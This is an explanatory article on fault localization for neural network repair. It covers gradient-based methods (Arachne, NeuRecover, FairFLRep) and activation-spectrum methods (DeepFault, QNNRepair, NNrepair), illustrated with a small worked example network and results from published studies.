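# Locating the neurons and weights to change before repairing a neural network

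## What does it mean to locate a fault in a neural network?

Neural network repair changes a trained network to correct specified errors while keeping its correct behaviour. The more common remedy is to retrain the network on more or better data. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that retraining may leave the original error unfixed, or may fix it but introduce errors where the network was previously right. Their method, Arachne, instead changes a small number of the trained network's weights.

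Many repair methods begin with fault localization, which means ranking or selecting the layers, neurons or weights that the repair may change. Limiting the repair to a selection gives the search program or solver a smaller problem. Researchers also expect a good selection to make repairs succeed more often and to preserve the rest of the network's behaviour. Those two benefits depend on selecting the right weights, but it is hard to define which weights are the right ones.

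### Layers, weights and a small example

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into another list of numbers, such as a score for each possible label. It does this in layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its activation. A common function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. A classifier's answer is the label with the highest score in the last layer.

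The following network is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two neurons in the middle, h1 and h2, and two output scores, A and B:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
- A = 0.1 h1 + 2.5 h2
- B = 0.7 h1 + 0.2 h2

Suppose that the correct answers are known for three inputs.

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Score A | Score B | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
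| (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.3 | A | B |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.1 | B | B |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 7.8 | 2.7 | A | A |

In a real network, a training program, rather than a person, sets values such as 2.5 or 0.7. It does this by reducing the loss, a single number that is large when the scores are far from the correct answers and small when they are close. For each weight, the program computes the derivative of the loss, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The derivatives for all the weights make up the gradient. On the input (2, 1), for example, h1 equals 3, so raising the weight from h1 to B by 0.1 raises B by 0.3 and lowers the loss. Training repeats such small steps over many inputs, changing all the weights at each step.

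### What a repair has to achieve

A specification states what the repaired network must do. It may list inputs with their required answers. In this example, the network must classify (2, 1) as B and keep the labels of the other two inputs. A specification may also cover a whole region, such as by requiring the answer B for every input with x1 between 1.9 and 2.1 and x2 between 0.9 and 1.1. A region contains infinitely many inputs, so no one can check this kind of specification by running the network on each input.

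Failing inputs are those on which the network violates the specification, and passing inputs are those on which it behaves correctly. Many papers call them negative and positive inputs. A repair method needs both kinds because, with failing inputs alone, it could satisfy the specification for (2, 1) by making the network output B for every input.

Sohn and colleagues divide repair into two stages. The first, localization, selects a set of weights, and the second searches for new values for them while all the other weights stay fixed. In *Arachne* (2023), the revised journal version of their paper, they repaired a classifier of clothing images with 100 neurons between its input and its output. That design implies 79,400 weights, of which localization selected about eight on average. If no combination of new values for the selected weights removes the error, the second stage cannot repair the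 network.

Not every method narrows its target this far. You, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, catalogue 36 methods and sort them by the level at which they act:

- **Whole model (11 methods).** These methods assume that the error comes from gaps in the training data or from the training process. Most of them retrain or fine-tune the network on additional or specially selected data, and any weight may move.
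- **Layer (11 methods).** The assumption here is that a particular layer has learned poorly, or that the network's structure is unsuitable. Such methods often rely on constraint solving or on formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically.
- **Neuron (14 methods).** These methods attribute the error to ill-trained neurons. They typically locate the neurons first and then search for better values for their weights, as Arachne does.

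Choosing a level therefore means guessing where errors come from, and the designer of a method makes that guess before looking at any particular failing input.

Two measures recur in evaluations at all of these levels. The repair rate is the share of previously wrong outputs that the repaired network gets right. The negative flip rate is the share of test inputs that were right before the repair and are wrong after it. The two have different denominators, which papers do not always state carefully. You and colleagues print a formula for the repair rate that divides by all test inputs, but their results only make sense if the divisor is the number of wrongly predicted inputs. Their network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, starts at 97.90% accuracy, so dividing by all inputs would limit the repair rate to 2.1%, yet they report 27.30% for one method. Sohn and colleagues use a similar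 measure to the negative flip rate, the break rate, which divides the number of newly wrong inputs by the number that were right before the repair.

The difference matters most when a network is already accurate. The MNIST test set in the study by You and colleagues holds 5,000 images, so at 97.90% accuracy the network gets 4,895 right and 105 wrong. Consider a repair that corrects 21 of the 105 errors and spoils 15 correct answers. Its repair rate is 20%, its negative flip rate is 0.3%, and accuracy rises to 98.02%. If the same repair spoiled 30 correct answers, the repair rate would still be 20%, but accuracy would fall to 97.72%. In general:

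new accuracy = old accuracy + repair rate × (1 - old accuracy) - negative flip rate

with all three measured on the same test set. A high repair rate is therefore compatible with a worse network.

The result of an evaluation also depends on which inputs it counts. A method may fix the failing inputs it was given without correcting others of the same kind. Sohn and colleagues used Arachne on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The classifier's most frequent error was labelling cats as dogs. On average, Arachne corrected 83% of these errors on the images that guided the repair and 71% on images held back from it. The second figure is a better indication of how the network would behave in use.

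### Fault localization in ordinary code

The term "fault localization" comes from software engineering. When a program fails some of its tests, a developer wants to know which lines to read first. *FairFLRep* (2025), a paper on repairing unfair classifiers, gives the usual rule that a statement is suspicious if many failing tests and few passing tests execute it.

Suppose a billing program contains a line that subtracts a discount. Four tests with discounted orders execute the line, and all four fail. Twenty tests without a discount never reach it, and all of them pass. The line is therefore ranked as the most likely fault, and the developer finds that it subtracts the discount twice. Comparing tests by the statements they execute is called spectrum-based localization. *ArchRepair* (2021) lists it with several other families of methods, including slice-based methods, which keep only the statements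 that could have influenced the wrong result. The paper also describes early attempts to apply fault localization to networks by finding vulnerable neurons and repairing their weights.

The basic intuition also applies to neural networks. Arachne, for example, looks for weights that have more impact on failing inputs and less on passing ones. The notion of a test "executing" a component is harder to apply. A test either reaches a line of code or skips it, whereas an input to an ordinary network passes through every layer and involves every weight. ReLU offers a partial counterpart to skipping a line, because a neuron with activation zero contributes nothing to the next layer. On the input (1, 2) in the example, h2 is zero, so the two weights leading out of it have no effect. But on (3, 0), which the network classifies correctly, h2 is three times as active as on the failing input. Localization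 methods for networks usually have to compare degrees of influence, so they can differ more in how they measure it.

A deeper difference is that the developer in the billing example found a mistake, a line that did something other than what the person who wrote it intended. The project's history will show the line before and after the correction, so anyone evaluating a localization tool can check its ranking against that record. The weights of a trained network normally have no such record, because nobody wrote them or intended any one of them to do a particular thing.

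### Why there is no single responsible weight

On the failing input (2, 1), score A exceeds score B by 0.5. Lowering the h2-to-A weight from 2.5 to 1.9 corrects the answer, because score A becomes 0.1 × 3 + 1.9 × 1 = 2.2, which is below B's 2.3. Alternatively, raising the h1-to-B weight from 0.7 to 0.9 corrects it, because score B becomes 0.9 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.9, which is above A's 2.8. Either edit satisfies the specification, since both passing inputs keep their labels, but the two edits affect other inputs differently.

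It is equally accurate to say that the network's score for A is too high or that its score for B is too low. Changing one of the remaining last-layer weights would also correct the answer. The weight from h1 to A could change from 0.1 to -0.1, or the weight from h2 to B from 0.2 to 0.8. A change in the first layer would work too. If h2 became ReLU(x1 - 1.3 x2), the scores on (2, 1) would be 2.05 for A and 2.24 for B, and the passing inputs would again keep their labels.

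Preferring the smallest change does not fully break the tie. The weight from h2 to A has to fall by more than 0.5, but the weight from h1 to B only has to rise by about 0.17, and the weight from h1 to A has to fall by the same amount. The rule may be sensible for choosing a repair, but it does not explain how the error arose.

Sohn and colleagues themselves ask, in the 2019 version of their paper, whether a misbehaving network can be said to contain a fault at all. They point out that people commit faults in code, whereas a network's errors emerge from training, and its developers expect some of them. Because the causes are "not explicitly committed", they conclude that no one can assemble a benchmark of them, and they use the word "fault" only for convenience. In the revised version, they say only that such a benchmark "may not be easy" to create, and they grant that people do commit some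 faults in networks much as they do in code, such as choosing the wrong kind of layer.

Researchers can work around the missing benchmark, but each method has a drawback. In 2019 the team stopped training early, keeping accuracy below 90%. This gave them plenty of failing inputs, but they didn't know which weights were at fault. For the revised version they planted a fault. They picked a weight at random from those with an above-average gradient and added random noise to it until the network's answers to at least 0.1% of the test inputs changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They then checked how high Arachne ranked the altered weight. They measured this with ROC-AUC, which here is the probability that the altered weight outranks another weight drawn at random, so guessing scores about 0.5. Over 30 repetitions on each of three image data sets, Arachne scored between 0.99 and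 1.00, and a random ordering scored 0.47 to 0.48.

This is good evidence that the ranking can find one weight whose disturbance alone changed the network's behaviour, but much weaker evidence about ordinary errors. Sohn and colleagues caution that in practice many weights contribute jointly, so each will have a less dramatic effect than in the experiment. The experiment also favours the method somewhat, because it drew only on weights with large gradients and Arachne's ranking itself uses gradients.

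Even knowing which fault was responsible would not fully settle what it means to locate one. Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, examined faults that people make when designing and training a network, such as choosing the wrong learning rate or loss function. They tested four localization tools on 22 faulty models, 9 from real bug reports and 13 from a tool that inserts errors deliberately. Scored against the one recorded fix for each model, the best tool had an average recall of 0.31, which means it identified just under a third of the recorded faults.

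Humbatova and colleagues then searched for other fixes. Starting from the faulty model, they changed one setting at a time, trained each candidate ten times to reduce the effect of chance, and recorded every candidate that performed at least as well as the known fix. They found an average of 69 alternatives for the inserted faults and 28 for the real ones. Counting these as correct answers too raised the best average recall to 0.61, though part of that increase is expected because a longer list of accepted answers is easier to match. The number of alternatives is more informative, because it shows that even when the experimenters knew exactly what had gone wrong, undoing it was typically one of dozens of equally good fixes. The study did not examine individual weights, but a network has far more weights than training settings, and there is little reason to expect fewer alternatives among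 them.

"Locating a fault" can therefore mean finding the weights that caused an error, or finding weights where a change would remove it with little harm to the network's other behaviour. The Arachne papers contain both ideas. The 2019 version describes a search for weights that are likely to be responsible for the misbehaviour, while the abstract of the revised version refers to weights on which the method can generate effective patches. Only the second idea is easy to test directly on naturally occurring errors. An experimenter can keep the second stage of the repair unchanged, vary the selection of weights, and compare the resulting repair rates and negative flip rates. The revised Arachne study makes such a comparison, using a random selection of about the same number of weights as the baseline.

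## How do gradients single out suspicious weights?

A repair method can compute the gradient of the loss on the failing inputs alone and treat a large derivative as a sign that the corresponding weight matters to the error. Arachne locates weights by combining this score with a second one. Later methods, including RepTran, have reused both scores. RepTran repairs transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

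### Arachne's two scores

In the 2019 version, Sohn and colleagues narrow down the weights in five steps:

1. Keep only the weights that lead into the output layer.
2. Compute the gradient loss of each, which is the size of the derivative of the loss on the failing inputs with respect to that weight.
3. Sort the weights by gradient loss and keep the top N_g, where N_g is 20 times the number of failing inputs.
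4. Compute the forward impact of each remaining weight, which is the weight times the activation it multiplies.
5. Select the Pareto front, meaning the weights that no other weight matches or beats on both scores while beating them on at least one.

One of their classifiers, for images of clothing, has 2,560 weights leading into its output layer. With five failing inputs, the third step left 100 of them, and the front contained about five on average. A search program (particle swarm optimization in 2019, differential evolution in the revised version) then looks for new values for the weights on the front.

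In the example network, the failing input (2, 1) gives h1 = 3 and h2 = 1, which produce scores of 2.8 for A and 2.3 for B, although B is correct. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Here it gives A a probability of 0.62 and B 0.38. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability, which is 0.97 in this case.

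With this loss, the derivative for a last-layer weight has a simple form:

derivative = (label's probability - 1 if the label is correct, or - 0 if it is not) × activation

The bracket is 0.62 for A and 0.38 - 1 = -0.62 for B. Multiplying its size by the activations 3 and 1 gives the gradient losses.

| Weight | Gradient loss | Forward impact | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 to A | 1.87 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | No |
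| h2 to A | 0.62 | 2.5 × 1 = 2.5 | Yes |
| h1 to B | 1.87 | 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 | Yes |
| h2 to B | 0.62 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | No |

The third step removes nothing, because there are only four weights. The h1-to-B weight has the same gradient loss as h1-to-A but a higher forward impact, and it scores higher than h2-to-B on both measures, so h1-to-A and h2-to-B drop out. The h2-to-A weight stays because it has the highest forward impact. Changing either selected weight can correct the error, as the earlier edits from 2.5 to 1.9 and from 0.7 to 0.9 did.

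Gradient loss alone might not be enough, because a weight's own value enters the formula only indirectly, through the probabilities. Gradient loss therefore measures how much a small change to the weight would help, regardless of how much the weight contributes now. Forward impact measures that current contribution. Sohn and colleagues keep the two scores separate because the weight with the most impact is not necessarily the cause of the error. Using a Pareto front also avoids having to decide how much each score should count. The drawback is that a weight can qualify on one score alone, as h2-to-A does here with a third of the top gradient loss.

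Forward impact can also exclude a good candidate. Lowering the h1-to-A weight by 0.2 changes the gap between the two scores as much as raising the h1-to-B weight by 0.2 does, for every input, because both weights multiply h1. The two repairs are therefore interchangeable in a network with two labels, yet only one of the weights is on the front. With a third label they would differ, because raising B's score would also increase it relative to the third label's score. Negative weights are also a problem because the 2019 formula, taken literally, ranks a large negative contribution lowest, although a strongly negative weight leading to the correct label could well be what keeps that label's score too low.

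### Contrasting failing inputs with passing ones

The 2019 version uses passing inputs only in the search, after it has selected the weights. A weight that matters to the failing inputs may matter just as much to many correct answers, and nothing in the five steps penalizes it for that. In the revised version of 2023, Sohn and colleagues compute both scores twice, once on the failing inputs and once on a random sample of equally many passing inputs, and combine the results:

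combined score = score on failing inputs / (1 + score on passing inputs)

Adding 1 prevents division by zero. The Pareto front then uses the combined scores. I-REPAIR (Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2022) similarly looks for weights that matter more to failing inputs than to correct ones.

The revised version also differs from the first in scoring weights throughout the network instead of only those in the last layer. The published pseudocode still lists N_g as an input, but no step uses it to make a shortlist. Forward impact now has two factors. One is the weight's contribution divided by the total contribution of all the weights leading into the same neuron. The other is the derivative of the network's output with respect to that neuron. The second factor is necessary in earlier layers, where a weight may dominate a neuron that has little effect on the output.

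The example shows how much the passing sample can matter. If we treat the scores as the network's output, the second factor is 1 for last-layer weights. On the failing input, the h2-to-A weight contributes 2.5 of A's 2.8, a share of 0.89, and the h1-to-B weight contributes 2.1 of B's 2.3, a share of 0.91. There is one failing input, so the method draws one passing input at random.

- **If it draws (1, 2):** h2 is zero there, so the h2-to-A weight keeps its 0.89. The h1-to-B weight supplies all of B's score, and its impact falls to 0.91 / 2 = 0.46. It still has the higher combined gradient loss, 1.31 against 0.62, so both weights are on the front.
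- **If it draws (3, 0):** The h2-to-A weight supplies 7.5 of A's 7.8, and its impact falls to 0.46. The h1-to-B weight has an impact of 0.51 and a combined gradient loss of 1.83 against 0.61. It wins on both scores and is the only last-layer weight selected.

Sohn and colleagues used a larger sample of between 107 and 277 failing inputs in their main repair experiment, which makes the selection depend less on which inputs happen to be drawn.

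The contrast helps forward impact more than gradient loss. On (3, 0) the network is almost certain of the correct answer, so every last-layer gradient loss is about 0.02 and the division changes almost nothing. The answer still depends heavily on the h2-to-A weight, since lowering it from 2.5 to 0.7 would make the network output B. When a network is confident about most passing inputs, as well-trained classifiers often are, the gradients on those inputs give little information about which weights their answers need, so forward impact has to provide most of the protection for those weights.

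Two experiments compare the revised method with ranking by gradient loss alone. In the planted-fault test, gradient loss alone came within 0.01 of the revised method's ROC-AUC on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The revised method had a clear advantage only on the clothing images, where it scored 0.99 against 0.92. The altered weight changed only 0.17% of answers on the clothing images, but 4.94% on the traffic signs. Sohn and colleagues suggest that gradient loss alone does well when one weight has a large effect, because such a weight tends to have a large gradient.

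The second experiment repaired naturally occurring errors. In the 2019 version of this comparison, using both scores succeeded in 63% of attempts on the traffic signs, against 27% for gradient loss alone. But each attempt targeted a single failing input, and the gradient-only version could change just one weight, so the extra weights may explain part of the difference. The revised study gives both methods about the same number of weights:

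| Data set | Errors repaired, full method | Errors repaired, gradient loss alone | Net change in correct answers, full method | Net change in correct answers, gradient loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.8% | 13.6% | -14.4 | -103.4 |
| Clothing images | 8.7% | 9.5% | -17.2 | -20.0 |
| Traffic signs | 13.0% | 10.7% | +7.5 | -8.1 |

Selecting weights by gradient loss alone repaired more of the targeted errors on two data sets, but it always left the network with fewer correct answers overall. Sohn and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that this method selects weights with little current influence, which the search then has to change drastically. The gradient-only baseline, as they describe it, also lacks the contrast with passing inputs, so it is unclear from the comparison which of the two additions helped.

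### Leverage is not the same as origin

A gradient describes the effect of a small change to a weight, but repairs often need larger changes. In the example, the gradient predicts that raising the h1-to-B weight by 0.2 will lower the loss by about 1.87 × 0.2 = 0.37, and the actual reduction is 0.33. For an increase of 1, it predicts a reduction of 1.87, which is impossible because the loss is only 0.97 and cannot become negative. The actual reduction is 0.90. Arachne's search may well change a weight by this much, because it draws its starting values from the overall distribution of weights in the layer. A ranking that holds for small changes may not hold for changes this large.

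The layers a method searches also affect which weights it can select. In the example network, the weight with the largest gradient is in the first layer, from x1 to h2, so the 2019 version could never select it, because it searches only the last layer. The weight's gradient loss is 2.86, and lowering the weight from 1 to 0.88 corrects the failing input while both passing inputs keep their labels. Any last-layer weight would need a larger change.

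A more basic limitation is that the scores depend only on the network's current weights and the inputs. Suppose two networks became identical to the example through different changes after training. In one, somebody raised the h2-to-A weight from 1.9 to 2.5. In the other, somebody lowered the h1-to-B weight from 0.9 to 0.7. Arachne would treat the two networks identically, because every gradient and forward impact is the same. It measures a weight's leverage, or how far the weight can move the loss, rather than whether the weight was altered. In the planted-fault test, the altered weight had high leverage only because of how the team chose it.

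Repeatedly selecting the same weights is not good evidence that the error began there either. In 2019 the team ran localization 30 times on samples of cats misclassified as dogs. The runs selected 86 different weights in total, compared with 145 when the failing inputs were a random mixture of errors. The team took the overlap as a sign that localization was effective, but some overlap follows directly from the formula for the derivative. When the network confuses cats with dogs, the bracket is largest for those two labels, so the weights leading into them get high gradient losses regardless of where in the network the confusion began.

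### Adding the training history

Snapshots of a network saved during training can provide evidence about the origins of its errors. Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022) use such snapshots in *NEURECOVER*. They criticize the 2019 version of Arachne for ignoring correctly classified data when it selects weights. They also assume that an error should be relatively easy to correct if the network once classified the same input correctly.

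Their method, NeuRecover, compares the final network with one from an earlier epoch, an epoch being one pass through the training data. In the experiments, this was the epoch immediately before the last. The comparison yields two groups of inputs: regressed inputs, which changed from right to wrong, and improved inputs, which changed from wrong to right. NeuRecover then makes five lists of weights, each containing the top N_g:

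- W_diff, the weights that changed most between the two snapshots
- B_reg and F_reg, the weights with the highest gradient loss and the highest forward impact on regressed inputs
- B_imp and F_imp, the corresponding lists for improved inputs

It selects the weights given by this formula:

selected = (B_reg ∩ F_reg ∩ W_diff) \ (B_imp ∩ F_imp)

The symbol ∩ keeps only the weights that appear in every list it joins, and \ removes the weights in the set that follows it. A selected weight must therefore have changed a lot and rank highly on both scores for the regressed inputs, but not on both for the improved inputs. The method considers every fully connected layer, in which each neuron receives input from all the neurons in the previous layer.

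Requiring a weight to score high on both measures is stricter than taking a Pareto front. In the example, if each list holds two weights, the failing input's gradient list contains h1-to-A and h1-to-B and its forward-impact list contains h2-to-A and h1-to-B, so only h1-to-B is on both.

Tokui and colleagues compared NeuRecover with Arachne using three network designs on three image data sets, after 5 or 10 epochs of training. They wrote their own version of Arachne from the 2019 description. NeuRecover's break rate stayed below 10%, while Arachne's reached almost 40%. But in all 18 comparisons, whichever method repaired more errors also broke more correct answers. NeuRecover did less of both in 12 of them. It left the network more accurate than Arachne did in 16, but more accurate than before the repair in only 7.

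Localization does not seem to account for most of this difference. NeuRecover also uses a different fitness function, the score that its search tries to maximize. Tokui and colleagues tested their method with Arachne's fitness function and describe this change as the one with the largest effect on performance. On Fashion-MNIST, a data set of clothing images, the break rate for one network rose from 1.5% to 20.1%, almost the same as Arachne's 20.5%. In five of the nine combinations of network and data set, repairing NeuRecover's selected weights with Arachne's fitness function broke more correct answers than Arachne did.

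Tests of the individual lists gave mixed results. Excluding weights that mattered to improved inputs lowered the break rate in seven of the nine combinations, while requiring a large change between snapshots lowered it in only five. That second requirement is the part of the formula most closely connected to origins, so the result only weakly supports the idea that the weights that changed most are the ones to repair. A weight may also have changed a lot for reasons unrelated to the errors.

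### Without a history, in practice

Companies do not always keep the snapshots. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, describe a project at Fujitsu in which nobody had recorded the training history. They used a simplified method, NeuRecoverLite, which replaces the regressed and improved inputs with failing and passing ones and drops the comparison of snapshots:

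selected = (B_failed ∩ F_failed) \ (B_passed ∩ F_passed)

This resembles Arachne's revised contrast, but it removes weights, whereas Arachne only lowers their scores. In the example, when each list holds two weights, h1-to-B is the only weight on both lists for the failing input. It is also the only one on both lists for the two passing inputs, so the formula removes it and selects nothing. The example exaggerates the problem because its network has only four last-layer weights, but larger networks also use the same weights for right and wrong answers, and the result can depend heavily on the length of the lists.

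The Fujitsu network sorted car images into seven classes, and the team had 10,186 images collected with security applications in mind. They wanted to repair errors on partly hidden cars and on front or rear views without making any correct answer wrong. They tried 66 combinations of settings by hand, with ten runs of each. For the partly hidden cars, they kept overall accuracy from falling but could not avoid breaking individual correct answers. For the front and rear views, they avoided both problems. However, when they required no newly wrong answers on either the training or the test data, the number of repairs fell to about 0 or 1. Some settings left the weights almost unchanged.

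Nakagawa and colleagues also varied how many weights the search could change. In a third experiment, where front and rear views became more common after training, they tried 16, 32, 53 and 76 weights, and 32 caused the fewest newly wrong answers. Selecting more weights was therefore not consistently better or worse, and the formula cannot determine the best number in advance. They highlight the results with the fewest newly wrong answers on the test data, so a team that had to choose its settings beforehand should expect somewhat worse results.

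### Localizing biased outcomes

The same scores can target a difference between groups of people instead of errors in general. *FairFLRep* adapts Arachne's localization to classifiers that treat one group worse than another, such as a gender classifier that makes more mistakes on women. The method still works on the last layer. It divides the failing and passing inputs by group and, for each weight, computes the following for gradient loss and then again for forward impact:

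score = W_neg × (disadvantaged failing / (1 + advantaged failing)) - W_pos × (disadvantaged passing / (1 + advantaged passing))

"Disadvantaged failing" means the weight's gradient loss or forward impact on misclassified inputs from the disadvantaged group, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The search may change only the weights on the Pareto front of the two resulting scores.

W_neg and W_pos measure how unequally the network treats the two groups. The paper defines them through expected and observed proportions, but they simplify to ratios. W_neg is the disadvantaged group's error rate divided by the advantaged group's, and W_pos is the advantaged group's accuracy divided by the disadvantaged group's. In the paper's example, the network misclassifies three of five women and one of five men, so W_neg is 60% / 20% = 3 and W_pos is 80% / 40% = 2. A weight ranks highly if it matters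 to the errors on women but not to the errors on men, and it ranks lower if it matters to the correct answers on women.

This version of the formula applies when the network predicts the sensitive attribute itself. When the predicted and sensitive attributes differ, as when a network predicts gender and the concern is race, the method groups the inputs by both attributes instead. The search then minimizes a chosen measure of unfairness. Its fitness function does not include accuracy, so only the choice of weights or the unfairness measure itself can protect correct answers during the repair.

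The evaluation covers four image and four tabular data sets, in 21 experiments with 30 runs each. For localization, the most useful comparison is with FairArachne, which combines Arachne's original localization with the new fairness-aware search. On image classifiers with racial or age bias, FairFLRep produced fairer networks than FairArachne on all three data sets by all four measures of fairness. FairArachne made the networks for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, less fair than before. When the classifiers predicted gender and the bias also concerned gender, FairFLRep gave more consistent results on three of four data sets. FairArachne did better on the fourth, Labelled Faces in the Wild, by two of the measures.

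## What do differences in activation between failing and passing inputs reveal?

A repair method can also look for suspicious neurons without computing gradients. It runs the network on failing and passing inputs, records each neuron's activation, and picks out neurons whose activations differ between the two groups. The simplest way uses spectrum-based formulas from software engineering and treats an active neuron like an executed line of code.

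### Counting how often a neuron is active

Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, describe their method as the first to apply fault localization to neural networks. It counts a neuron as active on an input if its activation exceeds a chosen threshold. For every neuron in the hidden layers, the ones between input and output, this gives four counts, which together form the neuron's hit spectrum:

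- AF, the number of failing inputs on which the neuron is active
- NF, the number of failing inputs on which it is not active
- AP, the number of passing inputs on which it is active
- NP, the number of passing inputs on which it is not active

A formula then turns the counts into a suspiciousness score. Two common ones are Tarantula and Ochiai:

Tarantula = (AF / (AF + NF)) / (AF / (AF + NF) + AP / (AP + NP))

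Ochiai = AF / √((AF + NF) × (AF + AP))

Tarantula scores a neuron by comparing the share of failing inputs that activate it with the share of passing inputs that do. The score is 0.5 if the shares are equal and 1 if only failing inputs activate the neuron. The Ochiai score is high if the neuron is active on most failing inputs and most of the inputs that activate it are failing.

In the example network, with a threshold of zero, the scores are:

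| Neuron | Active on failing inputs | Active on passing inputs | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| h2 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Both formulas rank h2 as more suspicious than h1, because h2 is inactive on the passing input (1, 2). Since h1 is active on all three inputs, counting activations cannot link it to the error, even though raising the weight from h1 to B is one possible repair. The counts also leave out how active a neuron is, so it makes no difference that h2 is much more active on (3, 0) than on the failing input.

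DeepFault selects the k neurons with the highest scores, breaking ties in favour of layers closer to the output, but does not repair them. To test the selection, Eniser and colleagues altered images that the network classified correctly, changing each pixel by at most 10% of its range to raise the selected neurons' activations. They then measured how many of the altered images the network still classified correctly. For comparison, they did the same with randomly selected neurons, spread similarly over the layers.

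Eniser and colleagues used three networks for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. With ten selected neurons, accuracy on the altered MNIST images fell to between 13% and 40%, depending on the network and the formula, compared with 75% to 87% for random neurons. The formula mattered much more on CIFAR-10. In one network, accuracy fell to 20% with Tarantula and 16% with Ochiai, compared with 79% for random neurons. With a third formula, D\*, which divides AF³ by AP + NF, accuracy in that network was 90%, and across the CIFAR-10 networks D\* did not differ significantly from random selection. They attribute this to D\* selecting mostly neurons in early layers, which have less influence on the final answer.

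The experiment shows that raising the activations of the selected neurons tends to produce new errors. This is a weaker result than showing that changing their weights would remove existing errors. Altering an image also changes the activations of many other neurons, so the effect cannot be attributed to the selected neurons alone.

### The threshold and the number of failing inputs

The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. If the example network's neurons counted as active only above 2, h2 would be inactive on the failing input, where its activation is 1. Both of its scores would fall to zero, and h1 would become the more suspicious neuron. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, criticize DeepFault for needing an arbitrary threshold. They also use a threshold, but set it to zero, the point at which a ReLU neuron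 switches off. DeepFault's test networks used leaky ReLU, which has no such off state because it multiplies a negative sum by 0.01 instead of replacing it with zero.

A second difficulty is that accurate networks provide few failing inputs. The most accurate of DeepFault's MNIST networks classified 96.6% of 10,000 test images correctly, leaving about 340 errors. The method analyses each digit separately, so it had about 34 failing images per digit on average. With a single failing input, as in the example, every neuron active on it has the same AF, so only the passing inputs can distinguish between those neurons.

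Tarantula is particularly sensitive to chance. Suppose there are 100 failing and 100 passing inputs. One neuron is active on a single failing input and no passing inputs, while another is active on 90 failing and 10 passing inputs. Tarantula gives the first neuron the maximum score of 1 and the second 0.9, although the first could explain at most one of the errors. Ochiai gives them 0.1 and 0.9.

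### Comparing a network with its original

The counts are easier to interpret when a correct version of the network exists. This is roughly the case after quantization, which stores a network's numbers less precisely, for example as 8-bit integers, so that the network can run on small devices. The lower precision changes some of its answers. *QNNRepair* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses the full-precision network as a reference for repairing the quantized one. An input is failing if the two networks label it differently and passing if they agree, even if both are wrong.

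They also redefine an "activated" neuron as one that is on in one network and off in the other for a given input. AF is then the number of failing inputs on which quantization switched the neuron, and a high score means that the switch tends to coincide with a changed label. This is closer to the billing program's history than anything an ordinary trained network offers, because it records which neurons changed. It still depends on a threshold, so a tiny shift across zero counts as a difference, while a large shift on one side of zero does not.

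QNNRepair ranks the neurons of a layer by one of seven formulas, including Tarantula, Ochiai and D\*. For each of the top neurons, a solver looks for the smallest changes to the incoming weights that restore the on/off states of the full-precision network. The largest test used MobileNetV2, which classifies images into the 1,000 ImageNet labels. Quantization had lowered its accuracy from 71.80% to 65.86%, and repairing ten neurons in the last layer raised it to 70.77%. Repairing ten randomly chosen neurons worked almost as well. The four other networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and for one of them none of the repairs improved on the quantized version.

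The choice of formula made little difference in this test. Five of the seven formulas ranked the same four neurons in MobileNetV2's last layer as most suspicious. When Song and colleagues repaired 100 neurons using 1,000 images, those five formulas led to accuracies between 69.72% and 69.76%. Tarantula reached 70.61%, and a formula called Euclid reached 70.70%. Using fewer images did not clearly reduce accuracy, since Euclid reached 70.73% with only ten. More images give more reliable counts, but they also give the solver more constraints, so this result does not isolate the effect of the number of images on localization.

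### Activation patterns as a target for a layer

A suspiciousness score ranks neurons but does not specify their correct outputs. In the last layer, the correct label determines which neuron's output must be highest. For an earlier layer, a repair method needs another oracle, meaning a rule that defines the correct output. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) derives one from the network's behaviour on inputs it classifies correctly.

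NNrepair records which neurons in a layer are on and off for a large number of inputs. It then trains a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions about individual neurons, to find combinations of on and off neurons that go with correct answers for a particular label. Each combination, called an activation pattern, requires some neurons to be on and others to be off, while the rest can be either. For each label, NNrepair keeps the pattern that the most inputs satisfy. A neuron is suspicious if its state on a failing input differs from its state in the pattern for the correct label.

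In the example, the only passing input labelled B is (1, 2), for which h1 is on and h2 is off. If we take this as the pattern for B, h2 is suspicious because it is on for the failing input (2, 1). The pattern also gives the repair a target, which is to switch h2 off.

NNrepair next chooses among the weights that lead into the suspicious neuron, using a defect score:

defect score = average of |activation × weight| on failing inputs - average of |activation × weight| on passing inputs

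The activation is that of the neuron the weight leads from. Taking the absolute value avoids a problem with Arachne's original forward impact, which ranks large negative contributions lowest. But averages can hide differences. In the example, x1 contributes 2 to h2 on the failing input and an average of 2 on the passing ones, while x2's contribution has an absolute value of 1 in both cases. Both weights therefore have a defect score of 0, so the formula ranks them equally.

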